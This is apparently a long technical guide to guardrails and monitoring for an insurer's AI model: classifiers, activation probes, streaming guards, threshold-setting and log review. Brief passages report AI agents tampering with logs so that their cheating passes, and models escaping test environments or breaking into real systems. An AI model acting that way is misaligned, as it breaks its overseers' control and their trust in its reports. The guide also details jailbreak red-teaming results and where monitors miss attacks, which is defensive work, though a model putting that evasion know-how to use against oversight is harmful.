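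A difference this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore occur by chance about one time in four. For the final system against the older one, the probability is about 0.15. The three newer systems all judge whole exchanges, and pooling them gives 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system. This lowers the probability to about 0.045. That is better evidence, although Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between tests. The calculation also treats queries as independent, when one skilled person may send thousands while refining a single idea.

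The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that the classifier largely determines how well the whole system resists attack. They may be right, but this test can't confirm it.

The exchange classifier also took longer to jailbreak. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks of the older design that got answers to all eight questions, and they reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. They found only one such jailbreak of the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

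The bigger limitation for the insurer is that these figures don't measure how well an exchange classifier would separate coaching for a false burglary claim from an honest claim, which uses the same vocabulary. A classifier can be strict about nerve agents and refuse almost no customers, because they hardly ever ask an insurance assistant about them.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

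The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design because a larger model was now reading the replies. Anthropic cut the cost with a *cascade*. A small classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the main classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the first stage can flag far more exchanges than a filter that blocks them. Anthropic's first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.

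This carries the same danger as the risk gate that Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned, because the second stage never checks what the first one clears. Anthropic reduced that danger by setting the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its past red-team attacks. The first stage also keeps scoring as the model writes the reply, so it can still escalate an exchange that starts harmlessly.

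The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, with almost the same rate of serious weaknesses. A newer main classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself reduced compute by a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it checked everything. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks that worked across the questions, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

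### Reading the model's own activations

The next step was to replace the small classifier with something that costs almost nothing. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, which the model uses to choose the next token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads those numbers while the model generates text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

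$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The score $z_t$ can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability of harm.

A probe like this is jumpy, since one odd token can produce a very high score. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

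$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose the assistant is telling a real burglary victim what to photograph, and every token scores −3 except the word "forced", which scores 5. Scored alone, that word gives a 99% probability of harm. Averaged with the fifteen tokens before it, the score is −2.5 and the probability about 8%. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the reply turns harmful and every token from then on scores 2, the average doesn't rise above zero until the tenth harmful token. In live use, Anthropic replaces this sixteen-token average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number.

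Training has a further difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies can begin with the same harmless sentence before one of them goes wrong. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on that sentence, since it appears under both labels. Anthropic's training instead weights each token's error by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

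With $\tau = 1$, as in the experiments, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a very large one for a confident false alarm on a harmless reply.

On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. It beat the small classifier and almost matched the main one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Whichever detector was being tested, an attack counted as blocked if it was flagged at any point, even after much of the harmful text had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

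For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

### The final system in shadow

In the final system, the probe watches every reply and sends suspicious exchanges to the main classifier, which Anthropic trained from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system then combines the two scores:

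$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe scores an exchange at 1 (mildly suspicious) and the classifier scores it at −2 (harmless), the combined score is −0.35, slightly on the harmless side. Combining them works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. The probe and the main classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. This is a useful exception to the pattern discussed earlier, in which layers often failed together.

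Anthropic tested the system in a *shadow deployment* on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new guardrail scores real use and records what it would have done, but doesn't act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At the insurer's volume, that flag rate would mean about 500 flagged conversations a month. Nobody reported how many of the flagged queries were harmless, so the false refusal rate is unknown.

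Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's flag rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for an earlier version. Their own table has a fairer comparison, the 0.073% measured for their rebuild of the older design. The final system flagged slightly more than the two-stage cascade (0.036%) but used an eighth as much compute.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The system used less than one fortieth of the compute of the first exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from the newer main classifier, so an operator can't get all of it by copying the design. But if the insurer's probe also escalated 5.5% of traffic, its compute-heavy classifier would process only about one eighteenth of the total.

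### Probes outside Anthropic

Because the insurer holds the weights, it can build its own probe, which a customer of a hosted model normally can't. By January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Referring the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure to a language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

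Probes have given encouraging results on open-weight models, though mostly in tests where nobody tried to evade them. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size, and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three public datasets. The 99% was on a dataset of jailbreaks, but these were not written to evade the probe. In preliminary tests on Gemma 3 27B, the probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) outperformed much larger language models used as monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found probes about as good as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations where an error could do serious harm, and recommends them as the first stage of a cascade.

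In November 2026, Reflection AI, which makes the 501-billion-parameter model Beam, published the most thorough test of a probe in a working server. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, trained on one of Beam's layers. Unlike Anthropic's, it carries a summary of the conversation from token to token, as the sequence models in the previous section do. The team divided recorded sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label more than a million of them. They then compared the probe with Kimi K3, a language model that read the same sessions as text. Both had thresholds meant to flag about 5% of harmless sessions.

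| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions with harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The main difference is in the first row, but the two detectors were almost equally good at recognising that a session contained harm. The probe was better at finding where the harm occurred, which matters if the system has to stop a reply midway but much less if the insurer only wants to review the conversation afterwards. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe was also better at recognising harmful sessions, 80.2% to 64.9%. The probe was trained on labels made under the same rules as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt.

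Even this probe was often late. In 66% of the 2,828 sessions with harm, the first alert came before or during the first harmful chunk. It came later in 28%, and the remaining 6% had no alert.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alerts came before the answer began. For 16 of 88 harmful goals, at least one attack still went undetected. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these results are more comparable to Bayoumi and colleagues' tests with fixed prompts than to their tests with ten tries.

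A probe needs few calculations, but running one takes some server capacity. Beam ran on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users, and the server released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but meant buying 25% more hardware. Few customers would notice an extra tenth of a second, so the insurer should probably let the probe share a processor.

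### Guard models that read one token at a time

An operator that doesn't want to train a probe can download a streaming guard model, a separate model that classifies text as it arrives. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a streaming version in three sizes, under a licence that permits commercial use. It reads the prompt and then each token of the reply, so it works as an exchange classifier. It flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe, so that one stray token doesn't stop the reply.

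Training Qwen3Guard to check replies as they are written required labels for individual tokens, which people find hard to agree on. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method in which several language models each complete an unfinished reply many times. If at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial, and another model classifies the text so far as unsafe, the method labels the latest token as the start of the harm. Without the second check, a harmless opening could be labelled unsafe because of what usually follows it.

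Checking a reply while it is being written is slightly less accurate than checking it once it is finished. On English replies, the four-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 score of 81.8, against 83.7 for the version that checks the finished reply. In a test on 813 harmful replies, the first alarm came in the sentence human annotators had chosen about 86% of the time. Detection was slower with models that write out their reasoning first, where the alarm came within 128 tokens about two thirds of the time. If the insurer's assistant reasons before it answers, some of that delay is harmless, because customers don't see the reasoning.

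A streaming guard model saves more computation on longer replies. A conventional guard model that checks a 320-token reply every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, reads 1,760 tokens in total, while the streaming version reads 320. The streaming model still needs its own space on a graphics processor, which a probe mostly avoids. Its developers also warn that it may miss paraphrased or disguised content.

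Other designs check at different intervals or need simpler labels. *SentGuard* (2026) buffers text and checks it sentence by sentence to avoid judging half a phrase. *Kelp* (2025) reads the main model's internal states, needs labels only for whole replies and had higher F1 scores than streaming Qwen3Guard in most of its comparisons. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that its own model, StreamGuard, is among the strongest that work token by token.

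After an alarm, a system can also revise the reply instead of stopping it. In another experiment with Qwen3Guard, the system held back the latest 40 tokens. When the guard flagged the text, the system rewound the reply and steered the model towards a safer version, up to five times. The share of safe replies from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. For the insurer's honest customers, this would be kinder than cutting a reply off mid-sentence. After a false alarm, a burglary victim would get a slightly late, perhaps more cautious answer.

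### What a probe would take to build

Reflection AI integrated its probe into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, and published instructions, so the insurer can use the same software. Suitable training examples are harder to find because no public collection covers coaching for false insurance claims. The insurer would have to label its own red-team conversations and add many honest conversations about burglary, fire and flood.

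A probe may not need a million chunks of training data. Anthropic's simple probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training data. Reflection AI's probe was still improving at a million chunks, but with 10,000 it did no better than a simpler one with no memory of earlier tokens. An insurer with a few thousand examples should therefore start with the simpler kind.

A probe that is meant to interrupt the assistant needs training examples that mark where the harmful part begins. When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on one label per session, the probes were slightly better at recognising bad sessions but much worse at finding the harmful part. The score for locating harmful assistance fell from 0.86 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

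A probe is also trained for one version of one model. If the insurer fine-tunes the assistant or moves to a new release, the activations change, and the probe's weights may no longer fit them. The insurer would have to retest the probe and probably retrain it, which is a reason to keep the labelled conversations. A separate guard model such as Qwen3Guard can stay as it is, although it may work less well on the new model's replies.

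The insurer can then run the probe in shadow for a month, as Anthropic did, before letting it interrupt anyone. Analysts read the replies it would have stopped to see how often it wrongly flags honest customers. This tells them very little about the attacks it misses, because those look like every other conversation in the log. The red team should therefore send some known attacks through the live assistant that month.

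## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

After a month in shadow mode, the insurer has a score for every conversation and must choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold stops more attacks but interrupts more honest customers. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes people who leave a classifier at its default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether that suits their task.

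### Ninety attacks among 590 flags

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the insurer's million monthly conversations is malicious, which makes 100 attacks. At the chosen threshold, the guardrail flags 90% of the attacks and 0.05% of everything else. That gives 90 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 500} \approx 15\%$$

Even a 0.05% false alarm rate produces many false alarms here, because it applies to 999,900 conversations, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 100. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are, which the insurer doesn't know in advance. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were malicious, about 64% of the same guardrail's alarms would be correct, compared with less than 2% if it were 1 in 100,000.

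Rare attacks also make the usual test scores hard to interpret. This guardrail would have an F1 score of 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, but only 0.26 on the insurer's traffic. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* averages F1 scores over three public datasets. About 7% of the prompts in one dataset are toxic and 44% in another are unsafe, so the average is a poor guide to how often a flag would be right in the insurer's service.

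Artificial Analysis did this work in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those it tested. It advises operators to lean towards the less harmful error, and suggests letting more content through in consumer chat but accepting more false alarms in clinical tools or child safety. The insurer has reason to set a lenient threshold for answering questions and a strict one for opening claims.

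To compare two thresholds, the insurer should look at how many more attacks the lower one catches and how many more false alarms it raises. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 95 attacks instead of 90, but would flag 2,000 honest conversations instead of 500. The five extra attacks come with 1,500 extra false alarms, or 300 each, even though the average across all 95 attacks is only about 21. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if stopping one more attack is worth inconveniencing 300 more customers.

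### Twenty chances to be wrong

The figures above count whole conversations. A filter that judges each message separately has a new chance to make a mistake every time the customer writes. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts an innocent 20-message conversation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

To keep the rate for such conversations at 0.05%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one message in 40,000.

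In practice the errors won't be independent. A burglary victim who mentions a crowbar once will probably mention it again, so false alarms will cluster in the same conversations. If they clustered completely, the filter would interrupt only 0.5% of conversations, but it would interrupt those at every message. The true figure is probably between 0.5% and 9.5%. The insurer can measure it by running the filter on complete conversations and counting how many contain at least one false alarm.

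### A threshold with a guarantee

An operator can also choose what share of attacks it wants to stop, then find the threshold that achieves it. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), a November paper from Layer 6 AI, does this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold with a known success rate.

Conf-Guard works with any detector that updates a score after each turn, meaning a message and its reply. In this method, a low score is suspicious. The system calculates the score before it shows the reply. If the score has fallen to the threshold $\lambda$ or below, the system withholds that reply and ends the conversation. The last turn the customer sees is therefore

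$$\tau(\mathbf{z}, \lambda) = \min\{t : s(\mathbf{z}_{:t}) \le \lambda\} - 1$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the conversation and $s(\mathbf{z}_{:t})$ is its score after turn $t$. If the score never falls that far, the conversation runs to its end.

To set the threshold, the operator collects $n$ malicious conversations and labels each with $\tau_*$, the last turn before the first harmful reply. The system has halted a conversation in time if $\tau \le \tau_*$. Let $H(\lambda)$ be the number of these conversations that the system halts in time at threshold $\lambda$. For a target $\gamma$, such as 95%, the operator chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

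$$H(\lambda) \ge (n+1)\,\gamma$$

With 99 conversations and a 95% target, $(99+1) \times 0.95 = 95$, so the insurer raises the threshold only until the system halts at least 95 of the 99 in time. A higher threshold would interrupt more honest customers.

The guarantee comes from ranking attacks by the lowest threshold that would have halted each one in time. If a new attack comes from the same source as the 99 recorded attacks, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The insurer's threshold is high enough for at least 95 of those places, so the system will halt the new attack in time with a probability of at least 95%.

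The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, which can meet the target by halting nearly everyone. It covers only missed attacks and doesn't limit false refusals. For a 95% target, the insurer needs at least 19 malicious conversations, and with exactly 19 the system must halt them all. With fewer, the formula sets an infinite threshold and the assistant refuses everyone.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 conversations that the insurer might have collected. About one set in twenty would produce a threshold that stops less than 91% of attacks. The guarantee applies to each conversation, not each attacker, so an attacker who can start ten conversations has a much higher than 5% chance of getting through at least once.

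The results also depend on accurate labels, because if a label places the first harmful reply one turn too late, the system can show that reply and still count as having halted in time. Zhang and colleagues had three people check a tenth of the attack conversations in three of their datasets, and the checkers agreed with the automatic labels 95.5% of the time on average.

### What it cost honest users

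The guarantee held in the main tests, but the number of false refusals varied greatly. For two of the test sets, Zhang and colleagues had one language model attack another with 13 multi-turn methods. For a third, they paired human-written attacks with harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. In the versions shown below, they told the attacked model to comply on the final turn of an attack, so the guardrail had to provide nearly all the protection.

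The table shows results for one open classifier, WildGuard, after the calibration described above. A second measure supplements WildGuard's score. It is each reply's average distance from the five most similar replies in a collection of harmless ones.

| Source of the attacks | Attacks missed at 1% false refusals | At 5% | At 15% | Target that leads to 5% false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 97% |
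| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1% | 85.5% |
| People | 75.3% | 47.2% | 19.1% | 44.5% |

An operator willing to refuse about 5% of harmless conversations could aim to stop 97% of attacks written by GPT-4.1, but only 44.5% of attacks written by people. Even when 15% of harmless conversations were refused, about a fifth of the human-written attacks got through, so a 95% target would have required refusing more than 15%. At the insurer's volume, that target would mean refusing over 150,000 harmless conversations a month to stop about 95 attacks.

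The human test set had only 89 attacks, so its figures could be off by about ten points either way. It also differed from the others in both its attacks and its harmless conversations, which came from people. The table therefore can't show whether its results differ because the attackers were clever or because ordinary users' chats are more varied than anything a model would generate.

The insurer might do better, because its customers discuss a narrow range of subjects and it has plenty of harmless conversations for the distance measure. But a fraudster asking about burglary sounds much like a victim. Zhang and colleagues had at most 208 harmless test conversations in each set, too few to measure a false refusal rate as low as 0.05%, so the insurer has to run its own test.

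### When the attackers change

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning the new attack could equally well have appeared anywhere in the list of recorded ones. The attacks as a whole must come from the same mix of people and methods as the calibration set, but messages within a conversation can depend on each other, and an attacker can adapt from turn to turn.

Suppose the insurer sets its thresholds using attacks by its own staff, and the system stops 95% of attacks of that kind. If a fifth of real attackers use a new method that the system stops only half the time, the overall rate falls to $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 86\%$. It may fall further as attackers abandon the methods that fail and share those that work.

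Zhang and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. They calibrated on ten of their attack methods and tested on the other three, which included gradual escalation. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, such as with Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 classifier. All the attacks came from the same model, and real attackers could differ much more. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, for example, Llama Guard 3 distinguished generated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly, but did much worse with attacks written by people.

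The insurer can reduce the gap by drawing its calibration attacks at random from several outside teams, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and recalibrating when it learns of a new method. The 95% figure then applies to attacks like those the teams produce. The insurer still has to judge whether it also applies to next month's fraudsters, because no formula can settle that.

### Alarming questions and ordinary ones

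Public benchmarks usually overstate how often a guardrail would refuse the insurer's customers. XSTest, one of the best known, contains 250 safe prompts that use words associated with unsafe requests. These prompts help find excessive caution, but they are a small part of most services' traffic. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several defences on XSTest and on 1,000 harmless queries from real users, and found that false refusals were consistently worse on XSTest.

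Suppose a filter refuses 15% of harmless questions that look alarming and 0.1% of all others. If 2% of the insurer's conversations contain such a question, the filter refuses about 0.4% overall, or 4,000 a month. The 15% benchmark figure would be almost forty times too high for the whole service, but about right for burglary victims, who would account for many of those refusals. The insurer should therefore measure the rate for each subject as well as the overall rate.

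How often models refuse harmless questions varies widely by subject. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), they refused on average 16.3% of those about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless borderline questions.

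The insurer can measure false alarms on its own traffic with little reading. In a random sample of 6,000 conversations, fewer than one is expected to be malicious, so the insurer can treat the whole sample as harmless and read only the conversations that the guardrail flags. If it flags none, the false alarm rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. A full month in shadow gives a more precise answer. The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the guardrail marks as suspect, and it sets an upper limit on false alarms. Reading a random 200 of the month's 590 flags would show roughly how many are mistaken.

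This method can't measure missed attacks. Analysts who read 10,000 random conversations would find about one attack, so the insurer has to estimate the miss rate from attacks it stages itself.

It also needs a comparison without the guardrail, because the model refuses some harmless requests by itself, as the New Brunswick experiment with layered defences showed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that refusing 99% of disguised harmless prompts would be catastrophic if the model refused 10% of the same prompts in plain text, and unremarkable if it refused 95%. That study's automated judge also wrongly flagged 61–70% of plain harmless prompts, so people should read a sample of the verdicts before the insurer relies on any automatic count.

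### Accuracy, delay and cost

Every guardrail product has its own balance of accuracy, delay and cost. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, Geada, Misiura and Cyril (2026) compared Red Hat's guardrails with Jev on all three in October. Jev is TypeSafe AI's *decision model*, and it returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. Red Hat sells software for running AI and was testing its own guardrails against another company's product. The comparison is a useful list of what to measure, but the insurer should repeat the test on its own conversations before using it to pick a winner.

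TypeSafe, which also has a commercial interest, says Jev typically takes 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens (Witteveen, 2026, *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*). If the insurer's conversations averaged eight messages and each check read 1,000 tokens, the checks would use eight billion tokens a month and cost about $336. The insurer would also be sending its customers' messages to another company, which it may have chosen an open-weight model to avoid.

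Airbnb ran the kind of test the insurer needs. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha compared classifiers on 10,000 examples from the company's own task, finding content that breaks its rules on transparent pricing. They trained a small open-weight model on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's examples, which raised its F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902, matching the best closed models. The trained model's median delay was 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jev was the most accurate ready-made model that answered in under 100 milliseconds.

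GPT-6.1 Sol caught 96% of violations, and 82% of its flags were correct. It returned a verdict without a score, so Airbnb would have had to rewrite the prompt to get fewer false alarms. The insurer has a strong reason to prefer a model that returns a score, because the operator can then move the threshold instead.

Gibson and Elmalaha found that the two large closed models were cheaper than a dedicated graphics processor only below about 15 to 30 requests a minute. A million conversations a month is about 23 a minute, so one check per conversation would cost about the same either way. With eight checks per conversation, the insurer would make about 185 requests a minute, and its own classifier would be clearly cheaper than the large models. Jev might still cost less than the classifier at that volume, since it was only about five times as expensive as the processor at thousands of requests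 a minute.

The insurer can't expect to match Airbnb's accuracy soon, because it has no comparable collection of labelled attacks. Airbnb's examples were also ordinary content, not messages from people trying to get past the classifier.

### Responses short of refusal

If the only possible response to a flag is to end the conversation, the 500 false alarms in the first example mean 500 customers turned away. A milder response makes each mistake less costly, so the insurer can afford a lower threshold and catch more attacks. Mishra and colleagues list warnings, added friction, logging and stricter rules among the possible responses. For the insurer, the choices might look like this:

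| Response | What an honest customer loses | What it does to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A moment to read it | May discourage a casual attempt |
| Restricted tools | Has to open the claim by phone or form | Can still ask questions but can't act |
| Slower service | Several minutes | Gets fewer tries in an hour |
| Human review | Waits for a decision | Has to convince a person |
| Ending the conversation | The assistant's help, unless an appeal succeeds | Has to start again |

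These responses suit different threats. Switching off the claim tool won't stop a fraudster who only wants advice on staging a burglary, so the system should also hold replies on that subject until someone has read the conversation. Slowing the service works best against repeated attempts, which accounted for most of the attacker's gains in the New Brunswick experiment. If the insurer limits a flagged account to one message a minute, an attacker who needs fifty conversations of eight messages will take almost seven hours. The limit has to apply across all of the account's conversations, or the attacker can escape it by starting a new one.

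The insurer can set a separate threshold for each action. It might show a warning in the 5,000 highest-scoring conversations each month, restrict tools in the top 1,000 and, if it has enough reviewers, send the top 590 to a person. It would end a conversation automatically only at scores where its own tests had found almost no honest customers.

Most people who receive a warning will be innocent, so its wording needs care. The message "I can't help with that part here, but a claims handler can" directs a burglary victim to further help. A message that mentions suspected fraud would insult the victim and probably wouldn't stop a fraudster.

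Anyone the system restricts should be able to appeal to a person who can read the whole conversation and restore access. Each successful appeal also gives the insurer a confirmed false alarm to use when it next sets the threshold. Appeals will undercount false alarms, though, because many honest customers will give up or phone instead. The insurer therefore also needs to read a random sample of flagged conversations, including those nobody complained about.

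## Monitoring live use and what it catches

The thresholds determine how the insurer's system handles a single message or conversation, but some misuse is visible only across many conversations. If forty people each upload one plausible invoice, every conversation may stay below every threshold, even though the forty invoices together are plainly a fraud. Live monitoring looks for such patterns across conversations, accounts and weeks, and a person usually decides what to do about them.

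A guardrail has to decide within seconds, using only the information available then. Monitoring can gather more evidence, but the attack continues in the meantime. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how far an attack has progressed when someone notices it.

### Attempt, success and harm

An *attempt* occurs when an attacker sends a message or plants an instruction. *Success* occurs when a forbidden reply reaches someone or a forbidden action goes through, and *harm* is the resulting loss. Success and harm happen together if the assistant reveals a neighbour's policy, but they may be weeks apart for a false claim, because the insurer doesn't pay claims the day they arrive.

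| Kind of monitoring | How soon it reacts | What it can come before |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each message, reply and tool request | Seconds | Success |
| Counting patterns across accounts | Minutes to hours | Slow harm, and further attempts by the same group |
| Rereading stored conversations | Days to months | Harm that develops very slowly |
| Reports from customers, investigators or other companies | Days to months | Usually only a repeat |

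Everything in the table happens during or after the first attempt. But attackers tend to repeat what works, so an alert that comes too late to stop the first false claim may still stop later ones.

Anthropic uses both fast and slow monitoring when it tests its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors check transcripts of earlier tests. They found faults in the setup that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

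### What to log and how long to keep it

The insurer already logs prompts, replies, tool calls, documents and the model version. For monitoring, it adds every guardrail score, the threshold in force, the account and device, and any action the system or an analyst took. Analysts can use the scores to work out what a different threshold would have done last month, and the model version to tell whether a jump in alerts began with a new attack or a model update. The log should also include replies that the system held back, since these are the best record of what attackers were after.

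Monitoring can miss incidents if the log is incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth case, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The insurer can check for a similar gap by comparing the number of conversations in its log with the number that the model server handled.

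The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that AI agents in an incident at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating pass.

Any check that could stop a reply or an action needs to produce a score immediately. Other checks can run at night, when processors are idle and a larger model can reread the day's conversations. Anthropic's second search shows how to do this at scale. A simple first stage searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for a closer reading. The same share, 1.9%, would be about 19,000 of the insurer's conversations a month. The insurer can also rerun the search over old conversations whenever it learns of a new kind of attack.

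That is possible only while it still has the conversations. If each one takes up 20 kilobytes, a month's text fills about 20 gigabytes, so storage costs are no reason to delete it. Privacy is, because the text includes addresses, injuries and lists of valuables. A reasonable compromise might look like this, subject to local law:

- Full conversations for 90 days, readable only by analysts who record why they opened them.
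- Conversations in an open investigation until it closes.
- Scores, tool calls, model versions and document fingerprints for 13 months, under a code in place of the customer's name. A fingerprint is a short code that comes out similar for similar documents.

Under the 90-day limit, transcripts may be deleted before anyone finds the problems in them. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January 2026, and the company found it in August. Under the insurer's rule, the transcript would have been gone by then. Anthropic's transcripts came largely from its own tests and training, so it could keep them longer with less risk to anyone's privacy.

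### Sorting alerts and deciding who may act

If an analyst needs five minutes for each of the 590 flags in the earlier example, reading them all takes about 49 hours a month. A small team can manage that, but only if it reads the urgent ones first. The insurer sorts alerts first by what the attacker could do next, then by score. An alert that involves the claim tool or another customer's data goes to the on-call analyst's phone at any hour. A suspicious conversation that can only produce text waits until the next working day, and the system holds the reply.

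The software also groups alerts that share a device, a document fingerprint or a run of nearly identical wording, so forty alerts become one case. An analyst who received them separately might dismiss each one as a mistake.

Some alerts need little sorting. The insurer can put the number of a fictional policy in a document that the assistant can read but has no reason to quote. Anyone who asks about that number has probably been trying to extract hidden text. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

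Authority to act should depend on how easily the insurer can undo the action. The software may switch off the claim tool for one account without approval, and the on-call analyst may switch it off for every customer, since people can still open a claim by phone. A manager must approve closing an account or accusing a customer of fraud. The insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody can tell whether an alert is real. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The insurer could adopt the same rule for its claim tool with little disruption.

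### Forty invoices on a Saturday

Suppose that, in an average hour, two honest customers upload an invoice that closely matches one from another account. They may have used the same plumber. If these matches occur independently, the chance of eight or more in an hour is

$$P(X \ge 8) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{7} \frac{2^k e^{-2}}{k!} \approx 0.0011$$

A month has about 720 hours, so an alert at eight matches would give a false alarm a little less than once a month. The actual rate would be higher because legitimate matches cluster. After a hailstorm, for example, half a town may use the same roofer.

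At 14:00 on a Saturday, the first of forty accounts uploads an invoice for a burst pipe and opens a claim. The others do the same, one every 90 seconds. The wording of each conversation is ordinary, and the permission check allows each claim because the customer confirms it.

The ninth upload, at 14:12, is the eighth match. The software puts the matching claims on hold, switches off the claim tool for those nine accounts and pages the analyst.

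At 14:20 the analyst opens the case, which has several possible explanations. A frozen pipe in a large block of flats could have produced a rush of honest claims. Someone might have broken into a plumber's invoicing system and added hidden instructions, in which case the customers would be victims. Or the customers might be working together. The analyst finds no hidden text. The plumber's address is in one town, but the nine homes are in six different regions. All nine policies are less than a month old, and the customers logged in from three devices between them.

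At 14:30, when 21 accounts have uploaded the same invoice, the analyst switches off the claim tool for any account that uploads it. The holders of the other 19 accounts upload it over the next half hour and have to phone instead. A manager extends the hold to all payments on the forty policies, and the analyst saves the conversations so that they aren't deleted at the 90-day limit.

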